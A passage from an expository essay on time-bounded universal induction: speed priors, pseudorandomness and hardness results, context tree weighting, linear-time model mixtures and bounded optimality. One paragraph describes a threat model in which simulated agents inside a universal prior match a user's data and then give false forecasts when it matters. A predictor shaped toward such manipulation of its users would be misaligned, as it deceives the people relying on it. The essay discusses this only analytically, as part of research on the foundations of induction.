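where $D_n$ is the expected excess log loss, measured with natural logarithms, and grows no faster than $\log n$. Suppose decoding takes $n^3$ steps and the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors in a million guesses. Leaving constants aside, the speed prior leads to at most about 4,150 more. If the source is deterministic, so that the informed predictor makes no errors, the limit is about 83. The bound allows errors to continue forever, but they have to become rarer.

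Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for deterministic sequences, but the proof doesn't carry over to random sources because length is counted twice. For $n$ fair coin flips, it shows only that the prior probability of the data is at least about $2^{-2n}$, which allows an extra bit of loss at every step. Filan and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that no good bound holds for such sources.

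Schmidhuber's boldest conclusions from the prior also concern randomness. If our universe is a sample from the prior, then anything that looks random, including when a neutron decays, is the output of a short and fast program. No observations support this conclusion, which Schmidhuber derived from the prior. He suggests that evidence may be missing because nobody has looked for it systematically.

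### What it costs to compute

Filan and colleagues also worked out how long it takes to approximate each prior to within a fixed percentage.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of length $n$ | exponential in $n$ | doubly exponential in $n$ |
| Data from a deterministic polynomial-time program | polynomial | exponential |

The second prior takes longer to approximate than Schmidhuber's because long programs keep more of their weight. To approximate either prior for a string, we run FAST until the programs we haven't yet counted can add little. After $k$ phases, they can add at most $2^{-k}$ to Schmidhuber's prior and at most about $2/k$ to the second. For a ten-bit string with no pattern, Schmidhuber's prior needs roughly twenty phases and the second needs a few thousand, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before.

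No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior closely on all strings. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's construction. If such a program existed, one could use it to compute, in polynomial time, a sequence on which its predictions are wrong at every step. But the loss bound would allow only a logarithmic number of errors on that sequence. A predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence must therefore take more than polynomial time, just as one that learns every computable sequence must be uncomputable.

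Fixing the limits in advance avoids this result. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk constructed a polynomial-time predictor for sources whose probabilities a program can compute within a chosen polynomial number of steps while reading only a logarithmic number of its instruction bits. A limit of $\log_2 n$ bits leaves only about $n$ programs to run. But as Filan and colleagues point out, the predictor may fail on a source that needs slightly more time than the chosen polynomial allows.

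*From SLT to AIT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies the regret bound to induction over programs with fixed limits on time and memory. The mixture's total prediction error exceeds that of any predictor within the limits by at most that predictor's description length, even if the true source is too complex to simulate. The optimality defence of computable hypotheses therefore also applies to fast ones.

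### Choices that a time penalty doesn't settle

A time penalty hardly affects the disagreement between agents A and B after a hundred ones. The programs for "1 forever" and "1 for 100 steps, then 0 forever" both run quickly, so they lose about the same weight. If one ran twice as fast as the other, the odds of 32,768 to 1 would change only by a factor of two. AIXItl's failure under the Gödel prior showed that a time limit also doesn't prevent a badly chosen machine from disabling an agent.

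The invariance theorem is also weaker for speed priors. Solomonoff's prior penalises only the length of the compiler, but a speed prior also penalises the time it takes to simulate another machine. Suppose a machine needs $t^2$ steps to reproduce $t$ steps of another. Filan and colleagues' prior then divides the weight of each translated program by an extra factor of $t$. For a program that runs for a million steps, this adds 20 bits to the compiler constant, and the addition grows with running time.

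A running-time penalty might help more with a stranger worry, which the computer scientist Paul Christiano raised about Solomonoff's prior. A short program could simulate a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using the prior to make decisions, they could make part of their universe match that person's data, then switch to false forecasts when the forecasts mattered. The regret bound limits total loss, so it wouldn't prevent one well-timed error. Simulating a universe might take $2^{400}$ steps, which Filan and colleagues' prior would penalise by 400 bits. That would heavily favour a fast program of similar length that predicts the data equally well. But if the best program without this manipulation also has to simulate a universe, it is penalised about as much, so the penalty doesn't help. A strict time limit would exclude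 both programs, though it might still admit a program that reasons about its user without simulating a universe first.

### Fast to run, hard to recognise

If we admit only programs that take at most $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, Putnam's argument does not rule out a predictor that takes $n^5$ steps. Exact inference over these programs is still intractable, for a different reason.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Suppose the code of a generator and a particular 256-bit seed together take up 1,000 bits, and the fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of 1/4. If the data come from this generator and seed, each bit doubles the odds against the coin. The two hypotheses are equally probable after 998 bits, and after 1,018 bits the odds are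 about a million to one in favour of the generator. From then on, an exact Bayesian predictor forecasts every bit with near certainty.

On real coin flips, the same predictor would keep giving forecasts close to 1/2. Anyone who could compute its forecasts even roughly in polynomial time could therefore tell the generator's output from coin flips, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. The data contain enough information to identify the seed, but extracting it may take nearly as much computation as trying all $2^{256}$ seeds.

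This argument assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. If they do exist, Schmidhuber's prediction about physical noise may be impossible to check in practice, because a speed prior could strongly favour a hidden generator on the data we have and no feasible calculation would reveal it.

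None of these hardness results depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation. Filan and colleagues' proof that speed priors take more than polynomial time needs no unproven assumption, and the argument from pseudorandomness needs only one-way functions. These may still exist, because an algorithm for 3-SAT can be faster than exponential time but slower than any polynomial. But the hardness of 3-SAT is no longer a reason to think that finding a seed takes exponential time.

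### If time-bounded complexity were easy

Russell Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990, without proof, that universal induction would become feasible if one-way functions did not exist, according to *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025). In 2023, Hirahara and Nanashima proved a version for the average case, in which a fast random process picks the source and the source then produces the data. An efficient predictor that succeeds on most such data exists if and only if one-way functions don't, but it can still fail on particular sources.

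Their 2025 theorem covers every fast source, under a stronger assumption. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. They assume that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate this quantity for every string and every time limit, with an answer between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)$ up to a logarithmic term. They note that this is equivalent to assuming that an efficient algorithm can compute $K^t$ for most random strings, if it reports failure on the rest and never gives a wrong answer. The assumption would hold if all problems in NP were easy on average, which may be a weaker condition than P = NP.

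Under this assumption, they construct a single predictor for all sources that a randomised program of $s$ bits can simulate in $t$ steps. The predictor's running time is polynomial in $t$. Given enough observations, its forecast is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions. If $s$ is 1,000, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, and each observation is a string of $n$ bits, the bound on the number of observations needed is on the order of $10^{14}n^2$. A second version, which has to know the total number of observations in advance, needs on the order of a million, but its running time is $t$ to a power proportional to $1/\delta$. Any predictor, however slow, needs on the order of 100,000.

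Hirahara and Nanashima run random programs, keep those whose output starts with the most recent block of data, and look at what they print next. They put most of the data into a library that the programs can read, much like the oracle tape of Ebtekar and colleagues, so the output has to match only that block. If the block is ten bits long, roughly one random program in a thousand will match it by chance. Without the library, the output would have to match all the data so far, and only about one program in $2^{1000}$ would match a thousand patternless bits.

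The programs could miss patterns that run across blocks. Hirahara and Nanashima rule this out with a chain rule. Under their assumption, describing each block given the earlier ones takes, in total, only slightly more bits than describing the whole string. Pseudorandom data would break this rule. A million bits from the generator above have a fast 1,000-bit description, but a fast program that reads the first half in the library can't recover the seed, so describing the later blocks would take about as many bits as describing coin flips.

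The assumption is false if one-way functions exist, and most of modern cryptography relies on them. The theorem does not give us a usable predictor, but it shows that the only obstacle to one is the difficulty of estimating time-bounded complexity.

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result without any unproven assumption. They construct a family of polynomial-time predictors, each with its own exponent. If a polynomial-time method can predict a source's next bit to within a fixed accuracy at nearly all positions, some member of the family can too. The user still has to pick the right member, because no single polynomial-time predictor can learn every polynomial-time sequence. Hirahara and Nanashima add that a large hidden constant may make the method too slow to use.

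### Learning in a world that runs fast

Some tasks don't require a learner to forecast the data. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that must label each item yes or no as it arrives. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the items, which may depend on one another in any way. A fixed rule from a known class, such as the class of all rules of the form "yes to every number above some threshold", determines the correct labels.

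The learner only draws samples from a universal distribution over fast processes. Sampling takes little computation, since it only requires running random programs up to a time limit. Conditioning the distribution on past observations is computationally hard if one-way functions exist, and the learner never does this. It uses the samples to find a small set of labelling rules that represents the whole class on likely items, and then gives more weight to the rules that have made fewer mistakes.

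Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that generates the items within the time limit, and let $d$ be the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds, $d$ is 1. Over $T$ items, the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$d\log T+d\,K^2\,2^{K},$$

up to a constant factor. The second term is about 100,000 for a threshold class and a 10-bit process, and about 420 million for a 20-bit process. With exponential computing time, a learner could replace this term by $dK$, which is 10 or 20. Voitovych and colleagues therefore avoid the intractable calculation at the price of many more mistakes.

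The guarantee also requires the true rule to belong to the class. If it doesn't, then for any learner that relies on samples alone, there are processes on which the learner keeps doing worse than the best rule in the class at a constant fraction of steps, even when the class is just threshold rules. The bound compares the learner's labels with those of a fixed rule, so it doesn't show that the learner could forecast the items or plan actions that change which items come next.

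### Kosoy's frugal prior

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy is looking for a *frugal universal prior*, her term for a prior that is broad enough to describe the real world but lets an agent plan with little computation. Kosoy thinks that adding time limits to ordinary programs works badly, perhaps because the limits are unrelated to how programs are built from parts. A *frugal compositional language* would instead build large models from small ones, using only operations that keep the computation needed for planning low.

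One candidate language for describing models has two operations for combining processes. The first places independent processes side by side, and the second nests fast processes inside slower ones. An agent can find the best policy for any model in this language in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. Twenty objects that can each be in ten states have $10^{20}$ joint states, far too many for methods that list every state, but describing the objects separately takes little space.

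Nobody has shown that such a language can express enough to be called universal. A project on the funding site Manifund builds on Kosoy's work and aims to find a more informative measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity. According to its Manifund page, the project is most likely to fail because it doesn't find the right abstractions soon enough.

Kosoy has also suggested that a time-bounded Solomonoff prior might be workable after all if we judge agents by a fairer standard. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after entering a 20-bit password. Without hints, any agent needs about half a million guesses on average, so large regret on this task doesn't indicate a bad method. The seed of a pseudorandom generator is similar, because it is short but has no structure that would help an agent find it. Kosoy conjectures that an efficient agent could meet a regret bound that allows for the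 exponential difficulty of finding such information.

Stating this bound requires separating the structure in the data from the structureless remainder. The usual measure of structure is *sophistication*. A string can be described by a program that halts on every input, together with an input from which the program produces the string. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program among the descriptions that are nearly as short as possible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that simply adding a time limit makes this measure useless, because every string then has about the same sophistication. A general-purpose interpreter with a timer always halts, so it can serve as the program for every string, while the input encodes whatever is specific to that string. Kosoy's conjecture therefore needs a different definition of structure.

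### A mixture that is cheap to compute

For some smaller classes, a computer can calculate the exact mixture quickly. The best-known example is *context tree weighting*, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. Each hypothesis in the class is a tree that determines how many of the latest bits matter for the next one. For instance, the prediction might depend only on the last bit if that bit was a 0, but on the last two bits if it was a 1.

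The number of trees grows very fast with the maximum depth $D$, which is the longest memory allowed. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3, and 458,330 of depth at most 5. The method handles all of them with one calculation at each context $s$, meaning a particular string of latest bits:

$$P_s=\tfrac12\,P_s^{\text{stop}}+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}.$$

Here $P_s$ is the probability that the method assigns to all the bits that have followed the context $s$. The first term covers the hypothesis that earlier bits don't matter. The second covers the trees that also look at the bit before $s$, which is either 0 or 1. At the maximum depth only the "stop" value remains. Multiplying out $P_{0s}P_{1s}$ would give one term for every pair of smaller trees, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ gives four products. The formula therefore adds up all the trees without listing them. A new bit changes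 the values along only one path, so with $D=5$ the method updates six values instead of one for each of the 458,330 trees.

The "stop" value comes from a predictor in Carnap's family, with $\gamma=1/2$ and $\lambda=1$. Unlike Carnap's predictor on its own, a tree with one bit of memory can learn that 010101... alternates. The mixture's total log loss over a million bits of this sequence is at most about 24 bits.

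In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI that uses a version of context tree weighting. The agent predicts percepts from past percepts and actions using an exact mixture of trees, but it chooses actions by sampling possible futures, because an exact search would take too long. It learned to play several small games, including noughts and crosses and simplified poker.

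Context tree weighting is fast, but it considers only a narrow class of hypotheses. With a memory of five bits, it gives a probability of about 0.995 to another 1 after a hundred ones. The switch at step 101 isn't among its hypotheses, because a five-bit memory can't count to a hundred. If the switch were real and recurred every hundred steps, the method would never learn to anticipate it. The user sets the memory length, or depth, directly, so this assumption is easy to find and dispute. For a fixed depth, the work per bit is fixed, so predicting $n$ bits takes at most a fixed multiple of $n$ steps.

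## Restricting the hypotheses to linear-time models

Context tree weighting is fast, but with a short memory its hypotheses can't count to a hundred. One way to widen the class of hypotheses and keep the speed is to admit any program that runs fast enough, whatever its structure. A *linear-time model* is a program that takes at most a fixed multiple of $n$ steps to forecast the first $n$ observations, so its average work per observation stays bounded.

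Nobody seems to have published a sustained defence of exactly this class. The closest is *Efficient Induction*, a LessWrong post. It starts from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can simulate the universe in polynomial time. It adds that physics seems to be local, so a logical circuit with a size proportional to that of the universe could compute each moment from the one before. "Linear" there means linear in the size of the universe, not in the number of observations. The properties of the class that is linear in the number of observations follow from existing results, mainly the regret bound and Putnam's diagonal argument.

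### Building the mixture

No program can pick out all the linear-time programs from a list, because it would have to work out how long each one runs on all possible data. We can get around this by imposing the time limit ourselves.

1. List all pairs $(p,c)$. The program $p$ reads the observations one at a time and outputs a probability that the next bit is a 1. The allowance $c$ is 1, 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of two.
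2. Let $p$ use at most $ct$ steps in total for its first $t$ forecasts. It can therefore save unused steps for later.
3. If $p$ overruns this limit, or outputs something that isn't a probability, use 1/2 as its forecast for that bit and for all later ones.
4. Give the pair the weight $2^{-|p|}/(2c)$.

Each pair now defines a hypothesis $\nu_{p,c}$, and the mixture is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p,c}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{2c}\,\nu_{p,c}(x).$$

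Every linear-time model is in the mixture, because some power of two exceeds the constant factor in its running time. We can encode programs so that their weights sum to exactly one. Meaningless texts then count as programs too, but they never produce a forecast, so the default makes them copies of the fair-coin hypothesis.

A 30-bit program with an allowance of 64 steps has weight $2^{-30}/128=2^{-37}$, so the mixture's regret against it is at most 37 bits. Doubling the allowance adds one bit to this bound, much as doubling the running time does under Filan and colleagues' speed prior.

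Being able to save unused steps for later matters for programs that count. When a binary counter goes from 0111 to 1000, four digits change, but the next increment changes only one. Counting from 0 to $n$ changes fewer than $2n$ digits in total, so a program with a counter can be linear-time even though a few increments take longer.

### What the class contains

The simplest members are *finite automata*, which have a fixed number of states. A table gives the forecast for each state and the next state after each observed bit, so each observation takes one lookup. Both hypotheses about the hundred ones are finite automata, as is any context tree with fixed probabilities. Models with counters can also produce sequences that no finite automaton can, such as 10 1100 11110000, where the runs keep doubling in length.

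Many physical simulations also qualify. The table shows roughly how many updates a direct simulation of $n$ observations takes if the system advances one moment per observation.

| System | Updates for $n$ observations | Linear-time by direct simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 1,000 cells | $1{,}000n$ | Yes |
| Pattern on a line that spreads one cell each way per moment | $n^2$ | No |
| The same in three dimensions | $2n^4$ | No |
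| 50 two-state quantum particles | $10^{15}n$ | Yes |
| Quantum system that gains a particle per moment | $2^{n+1}$ | No |

The need for accuracy can also push a simulation out of the linear-time class. In the comments on *Efficient Induction*, readers discuss three bodies moving under gravity. Simulating $t$ seconds takes about $t$ steps if every step needs the same amount of work. But errors accumulate, and correcting for them raises the running time to about $t\log t$ if the program needs more digits, or to $t^2$ or more if it needs shorter time steps. Chaotic systems can also take more than linear time. If an error doubles at every step, following the system for $n$ steps requires about $n$ extra binary digits, so handling the numbers alone takes about $n^2$ operations.

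The class excludes much less than these examples may suggest. It excludes no finite sequence of data, since a program can contain the whole sequence and print it one bit at a time. The definition also sets no upper limit on the multiple. If simulating a fixed-size universe takes $2^{400}$ steps per observation, the simulation is still a linear-time model, and the allowance adds 401 bits to the regret bound. The definition alone therefore doesn't exclude the simulated universes whose inhabitants might manipulate forecasts, and only a cap on the allowance would exclude them.

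*Efficient Induction* raises a further problem with measuring running time against the number of observations. An agent's observations don't begin at the beginning of time, so a model may have to work through a long history before its first forecast. If this takes $2^{40}$ steps, the model needs an allowance of $2^{40}$ steps per observation, even if all its later forecasts take few steps. A separate allowance for starting up would remove this oddity, but the designer would also have to choose its weight.

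### Computable forecasts that converge

Every hypothesis in the mixture gives the two possible next bits probabilities that sum to one, so the mixture does too. An agent that uses the mixture has no missing probability to interpret as death or ignorance.

The mixture is also computable, although it has infinitely many terms. Since we know all the weights, we can add up terms until the remaining weights total less than some small $\varepsilon$, which leaves an error of less than $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any string. For an accurate forecast, $\varepsilon$ has to be small compared with the probability of the data so far. The fair-coin hypothesis keeps that probability above a fixed fraction of $2^{-n}$, so we can always calculate when to stop, which no program can do for Solomonoff's prior.

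These properties help with the dilemma in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), which argues that defenders of universal predictors can't appeal both to convergence between agents that use different languages and to computable approximations. Suppose two agents each build a linear-time mixture in their own language, and each language can run the other's programs with at most a fixed slowdown. Both agents then give positive weight to every linear-time source. If such a source generates the data, both agents' forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and therefore to each other. Both agents' forecasts are also computable, so defenders can appeal to both convergence and computability for these sources.

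A version of the invariance theorem also holds. Suppose A's language needs a 1,000-bit compiler for B's programs and runs them 50 times more slowly. A time allowance 64 times as large covers the slowdown and adds six bits. For any linear-time model written in B's language, A's regret bound is then at most 1,006 bits higher than B's.

The agents can rely on convergence only because they agreed in advance which sources to exclude. Like the computable approximations that Sterkenburg criticises, the linear-time mixture can't learn every computable pattern, but its assumption is easy to state.

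### When the truth is slower

If the true source isn't a linear-time model, the convergence theorem no longer applies. The mixture may still predict well for a long time, because it includes slow programs that match the source until they exceed the time limit.

Suppose a 30-bit program needs $t^2$ steps for its first $t$ forecasts. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $t$, but if the program is allowed $c$ steps per observation, it stays within its limit for the first $c$ observations. An allowance of $2^{20}$ is therefore enough for a million observations. The program paired with this allowance has a weight of $2^{-51}$, so the mixture loses at most 51 bits more than the slow program over the first million observations. Over the first billion, it loses at most 61 bits more. If the slow program gives the true probabilities, Pinsker's inequality implies that, on average, fewer than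 1,800 of the mixture's first million forecasts are off by more than 0.1.

In general, let $T(n)$ be the number of steps a program needs for $n$ forecasts, and assume that $T(n)/n$ never falls. The mixture's regret against the program is at most

$$|p|+\log_2\frac{T(n)}{n}+2.$$

For any polynomial running time, this grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so the mixture does almost as well on polynomial-time sources as on linear-time ones. Leike notes that Solomonoff's predictor may similarly converge even on some uncomputable sources.

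However, this tolerance makes the mixture extremely expensive to compute. Putnam's argument shows how expensive. On the sequence built to defeat the mixture, its regret after $n$ bits is at least $n$ bits against a program that prints the sequence. Any program that computes the mixture's forecasts can be turned into such a program. If the result is 300 bits long, the regret bound gives

$$n\le 300+\log_2\frac{T(n)}{n}+2,$$

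and therefore $T(n)\ge n\,2^{n-302}$. For 400 observations, that is at least $2^{98}$ steps per observation, or about $3\times10^{29}$. A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this exponential growth, because the argument applies to every program that computes the forecasts. It doesn't rule out fast calculation on some kinds of data, but no method is fast on all data.

### What an affordable version gives up

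The obvious way to save time is to cap both program length and the number of steps allowed per observation. There are $2+4+\dots+2^{20}$ texts of at most 20 bits, about 2.1 million. The table's figures are based on 100 steps per observation for each text and a computer that runs a billion steps per second.

| Longest program | Number of programs | Steps per observation | Time per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
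| 20 bits | $2.1\times10^6$ | $2.1\times10^8$ | 0.2 seconds |
| 40 bits | $2.2\times10^{12}$ | $2.2\times10^{14}$ | 61 hours |
| 60 bits | $2.3\times10^{18}$ | $2.3\times10^{20}$ | 7,300 years |

Removing the many texts that are meaningless or duplicate one another would save time, but each extra bit would still double the number to consider, and 40 bits are only five characters of ordinary text. The earlier tide forecast needed a 10,000-bit table, which is far beyond any such cap unless the agent has a library where programs can look it up.

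With both caps in place, even a linear-time truth may be outside the class. Suppose the true source is deterministic but needs 1,000 steps per observation, and the best model within the caps guesses nine bits out of ten correctly and always gives its guess a probability of 0.9. That model loses about 0.47 bits per observation on average, or 469,000 bits over a million observations, while a model of the true source would lose none. The mixture's regret against the truth therefore grows without limit, even though its regret against the best model within the caps stays bounded.

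*From Entropy to Epiplexity* characterizes what the agent misses by using the shortest two-part description of the data for a given time limit. The description consists of a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained. The length of the model is the *epiplexity*, and the length of the rest is the *time-bounded entropy*. In the example, most of the 469,000 bits are entropy for an agent with 100 steps per observation. An agent with 1,000 steps could describe the same data with a longer-running program that leaves almost nothing unexplained, so how random the data are depends on how much computation the agent can use.

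Alternatively, the agent can run only a few programs at first and add others later. Suppose the pairs are numbered so that pair $i$ has an allowance of at most $i$ steps. The agent adds pair $i$ after $2^i$ observations, once the pair's program has worked through the past data, and treats its forecasts as 1/2 until then. After a million observations, the agent runs about 20 programs, whose allowances add up to at most 210 steps per observation. If we count each arithmetic operation as one step, the total work over $n$ observations is roughly $n(\log_2 n)^2$, only a little more than linear.

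This predictor still converges on every linear-time source, because each pair's forecasts are replaced by coin flips for only a finite time. But its regret bound against pair $i$ includes an extra $2^i$ bits, which is about a thousand bits for pair 10 and more than a billion for pair 30. The predictor needs little computation, unlike the full mixture, but it needs an enormous amount of data where the full mixture needs very little.

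The predictor can also fail on slightly slower sources. Applying Putnam's construction to it gives a sequence that takes about as long to compute as the forecasts themselves, roughly $n(\log_2 n)^2$ steps. On this sequence, the predictor loses at least one bit on every observation. Ebtekar and colleagues note more generally that any computable predictor can have infinite regret against a rival that runs in about the same time and confidently predicts the opposite. Adding such rivals to the mixture greatly increases the computing time, and the new mixture then fails against an analogous rival. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the best trade-off between computation and data as a separate problem.

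The sources that defeat a fast predictor can also be simple, in the sense of having short programs. The LessWrong post *Glass box learners want to be black box* cites Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. The staggered predictor can be described in a few hundred bits and learns linear-time sequences of any complexity. This is consistent with the theorem because the predictor fails on some slow sequences, including the one just built against it, whose program is hardly longer than the predictor's own. An agent that restricts its hypotheses by speed may therefore miss truths that an agent that prefers short programs would consider early.

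### Linear on which machine?

The boundary of the class depends on what counts as a step. For example, the data might be a series of messages, each twice as long as the last and followed by a bit that records whether the message is a palindrome (reads the same in both directions). To check this, a Turing machine whose only tape holds the data in order has to move its head back and forth between the two ends of the message. Comparing the symbols in pairs this way takes about half a million steps for a message of 1,000 symbols. A machine with a second tape can copy the message and read the two copies in opposite directions, which takes about 3,000 steps.

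The quadratic growth is unavoidable on a one-tape machine, so a model that predicts the final bit of each message runs in linear time on a two-tape machine but not on a one-tape machine. Both machines are universal, and the Church–Turing thesis gives no reason to prefer either, because it concerns what machines can compute, not how fast.

Even for a predictor that only counts frequencies, whether it runs in linear time depends on what counts as one step. Carnap's predictor makes each forecast by dividing one running count by another. If a division counts as one step, the work per observation is constant. A Turing machine that writes out both numbers each time needs more steps as the numbers get longer, so its total work over $n$ observations grows like $n\log n$. The claim that context tree weighting takes linear time also assumes that each arithmetic operation is one step.

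A reader of *Efficient Induction* asked which of two Turing machines is simpler if they have different numbers of states and their running times grow as n² and n²⁰. The author replied that Turing machines are "a horrible way to measure the degree of polynomial run-times" and recommended circuits, while acknowledging that circuits have problems too. One is that a circuit has a fixed size, so a hypothesis about a large universe would need a huge description. The post avoids this by using a short program that writes the circuit, for instance by repeating one small rule at every point in space, but this again requires choosing a programming language.

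The effect of the choice of machine depends on how the mixture treats running time. In the full mixture, a machine that is a thousand times slower adds only ten bits to the regret bound, and one that squares the running time adds about $\log_2 n$ bits for linear-time models. Under a strict cap, the choice of machine can determine whether a model is included at all. For example, with a cap of 100 steps per observation, the palindrome model is included on a two-tape machine, where it needs about three steps per symbol, but excluded on a one-tape machine, where it needs about 500 per symbol for a message of 1,000 symbols.

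### The weights still need a justification

Restricting the class doesn't determine the weights within it. Agents A and B still make opposite forecasts after a hundred ones, because both of their hypotheses have programs that need only a few steps per observation and so remain in the class.

Dogmatic priors are also still possible under this restriction. Leike and Hutter state that any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions is vulnerable to dogmatic priors if we can choose the weights freely. Their original hell hypothesis copies the universal mixture, which is too slow to compute for the linear-time class, but we can give each environment its own hell instead.

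1. Choose a linear-time policy $\pi$, such as "always press left".
2. For each linear-time environment $\rho$ with weight $w_\rho$, define a copy that behaves like $\rho$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. If $\rho$ takes 100 steps per observation and $\pi$ takes 20, the copy takes only a little more than 120, so it is also in the class.
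3. Multiply all the original weights by $\varepsilon/2$, and add $w_\rho/2$ to the weight of each copy.

While the agent obeys, each environment predicts the same percepts as its copy. So with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the added weight on the copies keeps a posterior probability of 10/11, as in the original construction. Every linear-time environment still has positive weight.

Such an agent can get stuck even in very simple environments. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI in any loop of a Markov decision process that gives a nonzero expected reward. It can also make AIXI pull one of several levers forever, if that lever's expected reward is nonzero. A computer can simulate either case with constant work per step, so restricting the class by speed doesn't prevent the agent from getting stuck.

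### Using only the models one can run

The main argument for the restriction is practical. Some people defend considering only computable hypotheses by saying that nobody could use any others to make predictions. *Efficient Induction* extends this argument to speed: "we can't use inefficient hypotheses to generate predictions", so we might as well drop them. But the post also acknowledges a weakness in the argument. The amount of computation needed to run a hypothesis depends on the size of the universe it describes, so limiting computation in effect limits the size of the universe. An agent that followed this rule would have to believe that the universe could be larger whenever it got a faster computer.

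A more careful version of the argument judges the whole agent instead of its beliefs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares several standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its information, but no such agent exists in non-trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking, so a chess program can meet this standard even if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long to move.

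Russell and Subramanian's "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" proposes *bounded optimality* as the standard for judging agents. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program performs at least as well as any other program that its machine could run in the same environment. By this standard, an accurate model is useless if its answer comes too late, and an agent can be right to use a fast model that is false.

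However, bounded optimality doesn't single out the linear-time mixture. Russell and Subramanian suspect that simple designs that are rational given unlimited time may be poor starting points for agents with limited time. They agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best decision procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. A program that tracks three well-chosen models could outperform one that divides the same computing time among two million.

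Fast models don't guarantee fast decisions either. For example, an environment could show the agent a logical formula and pay a reward if the agent's next actions spell out truth values for its variables that make the formula true. This environment is fast to simulate because checking an answer is easy, but finding one is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. An agent could be certain that it was in this environment and still be unable to work out what to do in a reasonable time.

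The standard also takes the task environment as given. Russell and Subramanian illustrate it with an automated mail-sorting facility, where engineers know a good deal about the letters and the deadlines. A designer who doesn't know the environment has to decide how much weight to give each possible environment when comparing programs. Those weights are a prior, so under bounded optimality the designer has to choose a prior instead of the agent.

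Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested in 1987 that researchers limit the complexity of the environment so that an agent could always find the best action in time. Russell and Subramanian report that Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against this in 1991. Engineers can simplify some environments, such as a sorting office, to suit their machines, but they can't simplify most of the world this way.

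### Quantum physics as a test

The fact that a model is easy to run is no evidence that it is true, and quantum physics is a good test case. The general method for simulating $m$ two-state quantum particles on an ordinary computer tracks $2^m$ numbers. That is about $10^{15}$ for 50 particles and about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist for some systems, but nobody knows a fast classical method that works for all of them, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

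*Efficient Induction* concedes that quantum physics almost certainly refutes the ordinary extended Church–Turing thesis. It proposes replacing circuits with quantum circuits, and considers this change much less arbitrary than it looks. The change may be reasonable, but physicists discovered the need for it by studying the world. A reader of the post mentions an earlier case from mathematics, where it once seemed that all computable functions might be primitive recursive, until the Ackermann function provided a counterexample. Someone whose prior covered only primitive recursive functions would have had to expand it.

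A defender of fast models can answer that the exclusion does little harm. Suppose a quantum computer prints the prime factors of larger and larger numbers. An agent with an ordinary computer can check each answer by multiplication, but no published classical algorithm would let it predict them in polynomial time. Believing in quantum physics wouldn't improve the agent's forecasts of the digits, because it couldn't do the calculation.

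The belief would still matter for other decisions. An agent that gave quantum computers zero probability would see no reason to build one, or to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break. People also draw quick conclusions from theories they can't simulate. We can predict that a cup of tea will cool without following its roughly $10^{25}$ molecules, and physicists use general laws to decide which approximations to trust. A linear-time class can contain those approximations, but it excludes the theory that explains why they work and where they fail, because that theory is too slow to simulate.

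A gradual penalty on running time handles such cases better than a strict limit does, because the agent can still come to favour a slow hypothesis. If the penalty is 400 bits, the slow hypothesis overtakes a fast one of the same length once it has predicted the data better by more than 400 bits. An agent that considers only hypotheses needing at most 100 steps per observation can never switch to a slower one, whatever it observes. One commenter on *Efficient Induction* writes that the enormous amount of computation physics requires has already falsified the speed prior. That is too strong, because the speed prior only makes such a universe improbable, and enough evidence can outweigh that.

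The agent could at least check for signs that its class is too small. If its best model assigns 90% probability to its predictions but only 70% of them are right, the designer has a reason to raise the cap. This check will miss some environments that are too slow to model within the cap. If no program within the cap can distinguish a slow source's output from coin flips, the fair-coin hypothesis will predict its own error rate correctly, and the check will find no problem.

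## What trained neural networks show about default priors

Computing an exact mixture over many programs takes a lot of computation, but a neural network can learn to imitate one from examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step to lower its loss on the examples. Trained networks predict text, images and much else well, although nobody has settled which prior they ought to have. They may therefore have a workable prior by default, which could come from their training data or from the way networks are built.

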